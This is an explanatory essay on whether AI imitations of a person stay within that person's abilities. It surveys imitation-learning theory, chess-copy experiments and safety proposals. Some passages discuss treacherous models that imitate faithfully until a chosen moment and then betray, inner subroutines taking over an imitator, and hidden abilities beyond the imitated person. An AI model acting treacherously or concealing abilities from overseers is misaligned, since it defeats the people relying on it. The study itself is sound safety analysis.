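# Does an AI trained to imitate one person stay limited to that person's abilities?

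## The claim and three ways to read it

An AI copy of a person is a model trained, or merely instructed, to act as that person would. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that imitate people, including copies of chess players, Supreme Court justices and dead relatives, and software that writes emails in the user's own tone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to let developers adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer questions as he would. *Mimetic models* (McIlroy-Young) reports that experts on Dennett's work could pick out his real answers only about half the time.

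Many people believe that an AI trained to imitate one person can do nothing that person could not do, and this sounds true almost by definition. A copy of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess, and a copy of a civil servant could do no more than a civil servant can. If the claim were true, a copy would be predictable and, for most people we might copy, fairly safe. But "can do nothing more" has at least three meanings, and the same evidence can support one and refute another.

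### The copycat and its appeal

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the plainest version of the idea in *Against mimicry*. He describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano values this guarantee because it is simple, robust and easy to understand.

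He also answers some practical puzzles. It is unclear at first what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation, so he imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the format the machine would use. The user may see things that the machine's sensors miss; the machine then predicts the user's behaviour as well as its own sensor readings allow. And where the person is simply bad at the job, as most people would be at steering a robot arm by hand, Christiano suggests imitating a person who already has help from another AI. That last step changes the claim a good deal. The model is now copying a person plus a tool, and any limit it inherits is the limit of the pair. (Christiano himself ends up rejecting the copycat, on the ground that a real machine cannot match a person exactly and so loses the guarantee.)

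Cohen and Hutter (2025) keep the guarantee and build on it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of anyone. They conclude that an advanced imitator would very likely not do both, since it probably imitates well.

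This is mostly an argument about conduct, but one of Cohen and Hutter's replies to critics depends directly on limited ability. The critic imagines a model that is continuing a story about a superintelligent machine and carries out the plot for real. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model is imitating a human author, and that no human author can write a plan for world conquest that would actually work. Most of the other objections they address concern a subroutine inside the model that is cleverer than the person it helps to imitate and takes control of the output. One can accept their answer about the author and still worry about the subroutine, because a model that imitates a person's writing could contain something more capable than that person.

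### What imitation learning is

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce recorded actions, without scoring how well the actions turn out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a simple example. A person uses a keyboard to steer a figure through a three-dimensional space, avoiding obstacles on the way to a target. At each step, a program records the situation (the figure's position and direction, and the positions of nearby obstacles) paired with the action, which is the key the person pressed.

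The model uses that list to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies in this sense too. A doctor who saw the same notes on many different days might diagnose pneumonia on eight days out of ten and bronchitis on the other two. Her policy for those notes would then give pneumonia a probability of 0.8 and bronchitis 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, writes the person's policy as $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ and treats each recorded action as a random draw from it: $a_t \sim \pi_{\text{exp}}(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action.

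Training goes through the record pair by pair. The model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a situation, it outputs a probability for every possible action, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the action the person took slightly more probable. Over the whole record, the procedure aims to maximize the sum $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy and $\theta$ is its parameters. The sum doesn't measure whether the actions were good. If the operator walks into a wall at the same corner every time, assigning that action a higher probability increases the sum.

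Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for its results, whether or not a human would have reached them the same way, so a limit on ability seems natural for imitation but not for reinforcement learning. Engineers tend to list this limit among imitation's drawbacks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that current imitation methods "tend to be only as good as the demonstrator", meaning whoever shows the machine what to do. The phrase "tend to" makes this a claim about what usually happens in practice, which could change.

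### Ana, and three claims about her copy

Suppose a hospital wants an AI that imitates a diagnostician called Ana. For each case, she reads the notes and picks one of four possible diagnoses. She is right in 70% of cases (guessing among four equally likely diagnoses would give 25%). The hospital has a record of several thousand of her past cases, which lists the notes and the diagnosis Ana chose for each, but not the diagnosis that later proved correct. Engineers train a model on this record. For each new case, the model estimates how likely Ana would be to choose each of the four diagnoses. Ana may go wrong on the same sort of case every time, or on different cases on different days, and which of these is true will matter later.

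On the narrowest reading, the limit applies to scores, meaning that the copy is right in no more than 70% of cases when it answers as Ana. This is easy to test by giving the copy and Ana a large batch of fresh cases of the kind she normally sees and counting how many each gets right. Christiano's phrase "never does anything you wouldn't do" doesn't strictly imply this limit, because it is about single actions, while a score is an average over many. A copy could in principle give only diagnoses Ana might have given and still be right more or less often than she is.

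On a broader reading, the claim is that the model underneath the copy contains no abilities beyond Ana's. If so, neither a different instruction nor a little more training would get it to diagnose, for example, 85% of cases correctly. This is much harder to test. A single success would refute the claim, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that nobody has found the right instruction or training.

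Under the last reading, which is about deployment, the claim means that nobody can achieve more by using the copy than Ana could achieve alone. This covers everything people can do with software but not with Ana, who sees one patient at a time and goes home in the evening. A real case shows how different this is from the question of scores. According to NDTV's *Can't Reach The Boss?*, which relays a report in the *Financial Times*, Meta is developing a photorealistic AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to answer questions from a workforce of nearly 79,000. Even if its answers are no better than Zuckerberg's own, the AI could talk with all of those people, which he cannot do.

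One of these limits can easily hold while another fails. Suppose the copy gets 70% on new cases, but gets 85% when an engineer tells it to stop imitating Ana and give its own best diagnosis. The limit on scores has held, but the limit on contents has failed. Or suppose the model contains nothing Ana lacks, but the hospital runs five hundred instances of it through the night. Then the limits on scores and contents both hold, but the limit on deployment fails.

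Which reading matters depends on the concern. A ward manager who wants a stand-in for Ana cares about the model's scores. Someone who fears that the model might one day act on abilities nobody knew about cares about its contents, and a perfect record on the ward should not reassure them much.

### Two ways to build a copy

It also matters whether engineers train the model from scratch or adapt an existing one. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns only from the person's record, so Ana's copy would have to learn what a fever is from a few thousand cases. An existing model has already gone through pretraining, a first and very large stage of training on text or records from a great many people. Engineers usually adapt it to one person by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. Sometimes they only write a prompt, an instruction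 to answer as that person would.

Adapting a general model is attractive mainly because one person leaves so little data. The best measurements come from chess, where websites store every move by millions of players. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) began with Maia, a model trained to predict the moves of human players in general, and fine-tuned it on single players. On average, the personal models were more than four percentage points better than Maia at predicting a player's moves. Models that started from random parameters instead predicted significantly worse.

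This kind of fine-tuning also needs a lot of data. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report that the earlier method helped only when a player had about 5,000 recorded games, and that with 1,000 games it made the model worse than no fine-tuning. Their own method raises accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with as few as 20 games. Later designs fit even less of the model to the individual. In one of the methods in *Amadeus* (2026), training leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adjusts only a list of 128 numbers for each player.

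One example of adapting is a model trained to imitate Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, pretrained the model on 1.07 billion online games between players rated at least 1800, continued training on 26 million games that each involved at least one stronger player, and then fine-tuned it to predict Carlsen's moves in 17,561 of his games. Pretraining included roughly 45,000 positions for every one in Carlsen's games. On games held back from training, the model's first choice matched Carlsen's move 55.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 56.9% after.

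So nearly everything that lets this copy guess Carlsen's next move was in place before the model had trained on his collected games. Badanin made fourteen such copies and writes that they "mostly failed", because even the most prolific player leaves too few games to learn a personal style from. The playing strength of the Carlsen copy did not change measurably either: 1903 points against the chess program Stockfish, compared with 1890 before fine-tuning and a margin of error of about 19. (That scale belongs to the program. Carlsen's official rating of 2823 is on another one, and subtracting the two numbers would mean nothing.)

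Badanin also tried prompting a single model, trained on many top players' games labelled by name, to play like one or another of them. Across ten current players, it chose the right move in 54.6% of positions, against 55.5% for the ten separate fine-tuned copies. A model that can imitate ten people, depending on the name it is given, plainly contains more than it needs to imitate any one of them. Whether that surplus includes greater skill depends on who was in the pretraining data. Carlsen is stronger than practically everyone whose games the model learned from, but a language model adapted to copy Ana, at 70%, would very likely have been trained on the textbooks she half remembers and the case reports of doctors better than she is.

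### Wyeth's proposal to learn an emulation

One recent safety proposal depends on this difference. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) starts by imagining that we scan a person's brain and run the emulation on a computer, faster than the original. The emulation would be more capable than the person and would plausibly still care about what the person cares about. Wyeth suspects there are very few other routes to a trustworthy superhuman system.

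If such brain scans were unavailable, he proposes learning the emulation by imitation, with a model trained to predict what the person does. To make prediction easier, the model would also receive recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily signals. If the recordings were always fresh, the model could detect a choice the person had just made, so the trainers would supply older and older recordings as training went on.

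Wyeth is less confident than Cohen and Hutter. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default, partly because predicting a person may take more ability than simulating one. His most emphatic advice is therefore "do not fine-tune a huge foundation model this way", where a foundation model is a large pretrained model meant to be adapted to many uses. He wants the engineers to start from scratch, so that the agent probably will not begin much smarter than the human even if the other precautions fall short. This is a hedged limit on contents. It applies to the agent's starting point and works by keeping other people's abilities out of the training data.

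He makes no such claim about deployment, where his plan depends on the emulation exceeding that limit. Wyeth writes that once an emulation works, its runtime can scale with computing power, and he hopes to see people's emulations do safety research a hundred times faster than the people themselves. He also concedes that the approach would almost certainly scale worse than the usual method of pretraining a massive model and then applying reinforcement learning. The chess results suggest that the loss in performance could be large. Starting from random parameters hurt the models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained, even though the players had tens of thousands of recorded games, and a chess move is far easier to predict than what a person will do next.

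## When imitation does impose a limit: the mathematics of an exact copy

A copy is exact if, in every situation, it takes each action with the same probability as the person would. Christiano gave up on the copycat because no real machine can match a person exactly, but a short proof shows that the limit on scores holds for an exact copy. An exact copy also gives us something to compare real copies with.

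### Why an exact copy gets the same score

Suppose an exact copy of Ana works a shift in her place. The shift is a sequence: a first situation $s_1$, an action $a_1$, a second situation $s_2$ that may depend on that action, and so on up to step $T$. Write $h$ for the whole sequence and $h_{<t}$ for everything before step $t$. The hospital and its patients determine how probable each new situation is, given what has already happened; call that probability $\mu$. The policy $\pi$ determines how probable each action is. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of all these factors:

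$$P^{\pi}(h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(s_t \mid h_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}, s_t)$$

If the copy's policy replaces Ana's, the $\mu$ factors don't change because the hospital is the same, and the $\pi$ factors don't change because the copy is exact. So every possible sequence is just as probable with the copy on shift as with Ana.

A score is a number $f(h)$ calculated from the sequence, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the amount the hospital spent on tests. Its expected value is $\sum_h P^{\pi}(h) f(h)$, which depends on the policy only through the probabilities, so two policies with the same probabilities have the same expected score for any $f$. Ana is right in 70% of cases, so her exact copy is too. It also mistakes pneumonia for bronchitis as often as she does, and its expected score matches hers on every other measure, including those nobody thought of during training.

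Ana and the copy can still get different results, because only their odds of success are equal. The copy might get 74 cases out of 100 right in a week when Ana gets 66, and neither result would be surprising. If successes are independent from case to case, each has about a 4-in-10-billion chance of getting at least 95 out of 100 right.

Matching Ana in every situation is a demanding condition. If she reads the notes and also hears the patient cough, the cough is part of her situation, so a copy that receives only the notes is not exact. A copy that matches her on every case in the record but differs from her on a disease she has never seen is not exact either.

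This proves the limit on scores, but not the limits on knowledge or deployment. It deals only with outputs, so it applies equally to a program that has only Ana's knowledge and to one that works out the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases, then looks up her habits and prints what she would have said. It also compares one copy with one person, in the same environment, over the same number of steps, so it doesn't cover deployments where those conditions differ.

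### When the match is only close

For a copy that is nearly exact, we need a measure of how far two distributions over whole sequences lie apart. A common one is total variation distance. An event is any set of sequences, for example all those in which someone misses a heart attack, and the distance $d$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

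$$d = \max_B \left|P(B) - Q(B)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|P(h) - Q(h)\right|$$

For any score $f$ between 0 and 1, the two expected values differ by at most $d$. The difference is $\sum_h (P(h) - Q(h)) f(h)$, which is largest when $f = 1$ on every sequence to which $P$ gives a higher probability than $Q$ does, and $f = 0$ on all the others. The sum is then the total excess of $P$ over $Q$, which is $d$.

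So if $d$ is 0.03 over a run of 100 cases, the copy's expected share of correct diagnoses lies between 67% and 73%. A close copy might be slightly better than Ana, but it can't be much better. But the distance has to be small over the whole run, and small copying errors at each step can add up over a long task.

Total variation also gives only a weak bound on rare disasters. Suppose Ana has a one-in-a-million chance per shift of ordering a fatal dose. A distance of 0.03 allows the copy to order one on up to about 3% of shifts, 30,000 times as often as Ana. A hospital would want a bound that gets tighter as the event gets rarer.

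### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of that kind. They argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people usually have good reasons for keeping some things extremely unlikely. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash, but the learner in this paper never gets a restart. It starts out knowing nothing about the person and learns while it acts, and the person's choices may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

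The learner starts with a list of models of the person. Each model is a complete policy with a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. The list can be countably infinite; in principle it could contain every computer program that computes a policy, with shorter programs getting more weight. Whenever the person chooses an action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The learner's own actions don't change the weights because they provide no information about the person.

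At each step, the learner ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen by the engineers. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, the learner asks the person to choose the action.

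Suppose the learner is still considering two models of Ana when it reads a certain set of notes. The first assigns probability 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.2 to bronchitis, and the second assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner diagnoses pneumonia with probability 0.6, diagnoses bronchitis with probability 0.2, and asks Ana with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the first model is correct, Ana's answers bring the totals to 0.76 for pneumonia and 0.24 for bronchitis, so bronchitis is diagnosed only 1.2 times as often as it would be if Ana made every diagnosis herself.

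That factor is no accident. As long as the true person is among the kept models, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed hers. Asking her adds at most $\theta$ times her own probability. So at every step

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a) \le (1+\theta)\,\pi_{\text{person}}(a),$$

where $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ includes the occasions on which the person answered. As the questions become rarer, $\theta$ shrinks and the factor approaches 1.

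### The guarantees

Let $w$ be the weight the learner initially gives the true person and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The bounds all use the constant $s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$.

Cohen and colleagues first show that the questions become rare. In expectation, the sum of the cubes of $\theta$ over the learner's whole life is at most $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s$$

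This bound allows the learner to keep asking questions forever, but their frequency has to fall towards zero. For example, a $\theta$ that fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ would satisfy the bound, even though the expected number of questions would be infinite. Without this result the others would be trivial, because a machine could match Ana perfectly by asking her about every case.

The true model of the person also has to stay among the kept models at every step. This event, $E$, has probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, so engineers need to set $\alpha$ well below $w$.

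The next result concerns KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(P(h)/Q(h))$ over sequences that follow $P$. It is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite if $P$ allows something that $Q$ rules out. With the copy's distribution as $P$, the person's as $Q$, and both conditional on $E$, the divergence over the first $t$ steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \le \frac{s^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3} - \log(1-\alpha/w)$$

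The bound grows more slowly than $t$, so the average divergence per step goes to zero, but the bound on the total does not, however much data the learner collects. Because the copy comes first in the ratio, it may omit some things the person would do, but it won't do things she never would.

The main result is Theorem 5, "Preserving Unlikeliness". For any event $B$ within the first $t$ steps,

$$P_{\text{copy}}(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \frac{t^2 s}{27\,P_{\text{person}}(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{person}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

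As the person's probability of causing $B$ goes to zero, the logarithm in the denominator grows without limit, so the copy's probability goes to zero as well.

$B$ might be a fatal dose, or it might be a run of 95 correct diagnoses out of 100. The theorem applies in the same way to both, regardless of why the event is unlikely. A fatal dose is rare because Ana doesn't want to order one, although she could, while 95 correct diagnoses are rare because she isn't able to get that many. The theorem therefore fits well with Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator wouldn't wipe out humanity, which is also based on what people do. It limits abilities only to the extent that they show up in events, so it doesn't rule out the program that has the right diagnosis but prints Ana's.

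### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an invented job, in which a travel agency employee tells a restaurant team what three clients want. At each step, client 1 needs a recommendation with probability 1/4, clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise nobody does. The employee answers yes or no to four questions: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and food that looks good on Instagram. For each client and question, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 12 pairs of client and question, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible employees, and the learner's list includes all of them.

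The employee knows her clients' tastes. A client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time she recommends a restaurant without one.

With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the learner asked the employee an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations the clients needed. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The learner was still cautious at step 1000 of one run. For one combination of answers for client 2, the kept models gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, and the model with the most weight gave 0.222, but the learner used the lowest, 0.111.

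The result is encouraging for such a simple job, though 20 runs without a loss are compatible with losing a client in up to about 14% of runs. The theorems guarantee much less than the simulation achieved. If all the models start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The bound in Theorem 5 then drops below 1 only for events that the employee would cause with a probability below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. Every sequence of events that is possible with her in charge has a probability of at least about $10^{-102{,}000}$, which is far larger. In this example, the bound is therefore at least 1, and so uninformative, for anything she might do.

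It does better on things she would never do, such as recommending a restaurant without a star to the client who always wants one. Her probability of doing that is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The copy can make this mistake only if the true employee's model drops out of the kept models at some point, and the chance of that is at most $\alpha/w$, or about 5 in a billion.

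Part of the problem is that the bound shrinks only polylogarithmically, meaning in proportion to a power of a logarithm. For extremely small probabilities it is roughly proportional to $1/(\log(1/P_{\text{person}}(B)))^3$, so squaring the person's probability, which doubles the logarithm, divides the bound by only about eight. The limit on questions holds only on average, so the proof has to allow for the possibility that a very rare event might consist of exactly those sequences in which the learner kept asking for far longer than usual. Adjusting $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem either, because a smaller $\alpha$ makes the true person less likely to drop out, but $s$ grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

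### What the result assumes

The guarantees hold only if one of the models on the list matches the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues count this among their work's main weaknesses and accept that a model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They find it plausible that the copy will still avoid a bad event if the best model on the list rarely causes it, but they have no proof.

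Setting $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w$, and the paper offers no general method for making one. It does suggest letting the person make all the decisions for a while at the start. If many models make predictions that differ from her choices, the true model quickly gains weight. But if each wrong model differs from her at only one moment, the learner eliminates them one by one, and the true model's weight grows very slowly.

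Theorems 4 and 5 also require the environment to react the same way whether the copy or the person chose an action. A hospital may not meet this condition. A senior doctor might check the computer's diagnoses but accept Ana's without checking, or patients might be less willing to follow advice from a screen. The scores could then differ even if the copy's policy were exactly Ana's.

The learner was meant partly to address the worry that a clever subroutine could take over an imitator's output. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), posted on the AI Alignment Forum under the name michaelcohen, Cohen argued that asking for help when plausible models disagree would limit what such a subroutine could accomplish. Christiano replied by asking how many questions this would take. Some of the models on the list might imitate the person faithfully until a moment of their choosing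 and then betray her. If they did this one at a time, the learner could need a separate question to expose each of them. And if a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to write down than the honest one, there may be around $2^{100}$ treacherous models with at least as much starting weight, so the learner could need to ask far more questions than any person could answer.

Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter. A treacherous model has to work out what the person would do and also determine when to depart from it, so it seems to contain the honest model plus something extra. Christiano pointed out that a short program can generate and run a much longer one, so a part can take more bits to describe than the whole. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it takes the starting weights as given. It gives the number of questions that suffice for a given $w$, but not how large $w$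 would be for a real person.

It is also unclear whether anyone would build such a learner. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the same discussion that engineers would ever train on a large weighted population of models, since searching for one good network takes so much less computation. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy suggested approximating the method by training several networks from different random starting values and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. They might then all make the same mistake, and the learner would not ask because the networks agreed.

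### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Researchers have dropped some of these assumptions, usually by accepting others. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) deals with the case in which no available model matches the person, which it calls common in practice. It builds on work that handles such mismatches by treating imitation as online prediction, where a learner's average error falls as it adapts to new data. But Cohen and colleagues observe that earlier work of this type needs repeated access to identical copies of the environment, so it requires the restarts that their own learner avoids. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* also says that the basic limits of imitation without a matching model are not well understood.

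Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, keep the single life but replace the weighted list with the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. If the person (their "mentor") chose an action in one situation, then using it in another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. The learner's aim is to get through all the steps without a catastrophe.

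Plaut and colleagues first show that, even with this assumption and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, a learner in the general case must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain disaster in the worst case. They then give an algorithm for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless conditions. The algorithm's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. The mentor's policy must still be in a class that the learner knows in advance, although the class no longer needs to be countable. The mentor must also give the same answer every time in the same situation, which excludes an Ana who wavers between pneumonia and bronchitis.

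*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from avoiding disaster to earning rewards, in environments where some mistakes are permanent and no situation ever comes up twice. The learner's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, but slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, cutting the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth would take about $10^{22}$ times as many steps, and a patient's notes contain far more than ten numbers' worth of information.

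Both papers measure how far the learner's result falls short of the mentor's, so a learner that beats its mentor counts as a complete success. They prove that the learner will eventually do almost as well as the mentor. Unlike Preserving Unlikeliness, they don't rule out that the learner could do much better.

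## Why a copy usually falls short of the person

The bounds in the last section provide little information about a copy that differs greatly from the person, as real copies often do. Even the Carlsen model's first choice matched his move in only 57% of positions. An inexact copy could in principle score higher or lower than the person, but several ordinary features of imitation lower its scores.

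### The robot that should always fail

Sometimes the machine can't do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines someone teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials, the person stacks them successfully in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can easily fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

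We would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, and a measure of resemblance gives no credit for it. Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and stacks slowly the rest of the time. The KL divergence of the robot from the person is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.05} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0}$$

The zero is the person's probability of a slow success. It makes the second term infinite unless $q = 1$, when the whole expression equals $\log 20$, or about 3. By this measure, the best imitator knocks the pile over every time.

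The usual training objective, which raises the probability of the recorded actions, has the same result. Suppose the robot could manage a fast, 3-second stack once in a million attempts. The record contains only fast stacks and collapses, so giving probability to slow stacks doesn't improve the robot's score. It scores best by making the fast stack one time in a million and collapsing the rest of the time. Total variation distance doesn't favor the useful robot either, because it is 0.95 both for a robot that always fails and for one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

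Christiano concludes that a real copy isn't guaranteed to do only what the person would do. He thinks we shouldn't even want that guarantee, because the behaviour we want from this robot is something the person never does. The result depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. He thinks the sensible response is to maximize something instead, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour, though he would like to avoid some of the problems that maximization brings.

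The robot that always fails also shows that a copy can behave very unlike the person even when each of its actions is one the person might take. Any one collapse is in character, but the probability that the person would collapse a hundred times in a row is about $10^{-130}$.

The blocks example is simplified, but mismatches of this kind are common. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that perfect imitation is often impossible in practice, and gives the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors detect the road differently from how a human driver sees it.

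### How one mistake leads to others

Even a machine with all the person's abilities will make some copying errors, and in a long task each error can affect what comes next. For example, a copy of someone playing a racing game might turn slightly late and end up with two wheels on the grass. The person drove well, so the training record contains hardly any examples of getting back onto the road. The copy is therefore more likely to make another mistake, and it may soon be facing the wrong way.

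Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the copy picks a different action from the person's in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the person normally encounters, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one slip is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, a slip spoils everything that follows, which costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

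$$C(\text{copy}) \le C(\text{person}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost.

If a copy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step of a 100-step task, and no slip affects later steps, we would expect one mistake. If the copy can never recover from its first slip, it finishes without a slip only 37% of the time, and on average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off track. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from Kääriäinen for a milder case, in which a second slip cancels the first, which still gives about 29 mistakes.

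The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping at each step and never recovers once it does. Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average number of steps it spends off course, from about 4.9 to about 18.8.

If the person could take over after any slip and limit the extra cost to $u$, the bound falls to $uT\varepsilon$, provided the copy's error rate is still $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the copy itself gets into. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to meet that condition. Engineers train a first copy on the person's record and let it act. The person then goes through the situations the copy ended up in and marks what she would have done in each. The engineers add those answers to the record, train a new copy on all of it, and repeat.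 The record comes to include situations that the copy's mistakes lead to, such as having its wheels on the grass.

DAgger needs the person to be available to give answers, so it can't be used to copy someone who has already died. It also needs a setting where early copies can make mistakes. A racing game can be restarted, but Cohen and colleagues give the example of a software company's sales representative who emails potential clients. A copy couldn't start over with a real client after a mistake, and a simulation couldn't anticipate what all those clients might need. Similarly, a hospital would be very unlikely to let a half-trained copy of Ana treat patients to find out where it goes wrong.

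### The 2024 revision

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how small ordinary training makes the errors, and reached a much more hopeful result. ("Behavior cloning" is the plain method of training on a fixed record, with no further questions to the person.)

Suppose the person always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the copy first disagrees with her, the two are in identical situations, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a whole run is the same whether the copy or the person is in control. We can therefore use the copy's performance on the person's own runs to determine how often it will leave her path when it acts alone. The imitation learning objective described earlier, maximizing the logarithm of the probability of the recorded actions, keeps this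 chance small over the whole run.

If $V$ is the expected total score for a run, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\text{person}) - V(\text{copy}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible score for a run, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the copy loses at most 1.4% of the maximum score, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step earns points, $R$ grows with the length, and the total loss grows in proportion to it rather than to its square. (A real neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.)

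This result requires that one of the possible policies match the person exactly and that the number of possible policies not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same network at every step. The person must also be perfectly consistent. If she sometimes varies her choice, the loss shrinks more slowly as more runs are recorded. In the worst case, when every step earns points, keeping the same total loss on a task twice as long takes four times as many recorded runs. If no possible policy matches her exactly, the loss can again depend on the maximum score multiplied by the length, under one natural measure of the mismatch. When every step earns points, that product grows with the square of the length.

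Ana may well waver between pneumonia and bronchitis, and her brain isn't a neural network of any standard design, so the hopeful version probably doesn't apply to her. We can't learn much about someone like her from Foster and colleagues' experiments either, because the "experts" were themselves neural networks and each imitator had the same design as its expert, which made a perfect match possible from the start. The imitators' losses didn't grow with length when they made a stick figure walk or played the Atari game *Beamrider*. The losses did grow when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated expert.

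The kind of action matters too. Chess moves, words and diagnoses come from a fixed list, but steering is continuous, meaning the angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. These are worst cases, and the walking stick figure avoided them even though its actions were continuous. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. Still, the results give some reason to expect more trouble when an AI imitates a surgeon's hand movements than when it imitates her letters.

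Compounding error usually lowers the copy's scores, and it also makes it less certain that the copy will only do what the person would. The data doesn't show what she would do in situations she never recorded. The copy's actions there depend on how the network happens to extend the patterns it learned, and they may be actions she would never take.

### How little one person leaves behind

More recordings would reduce these errors, but one person produces few of them. Someone who spoke 16,000 words a day and wore a recorder for 60 years would record about 350 million words. A pretraining set of ten trillion words would be nearly 30,000 times as large. Even if the person spoke twice as much, the set would still be about 14,000 times as large.

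Almost nobody records every word they speak, so the usable record is normally far smaller. Someone who writes 1,000 words every day for 40 years leaves about 15 million words, and the same pretraining set would be almost 700,000 times as large. Much of that writing will be repetitive, such as emails confirming meetings, and it will leave out much of what the person knows.

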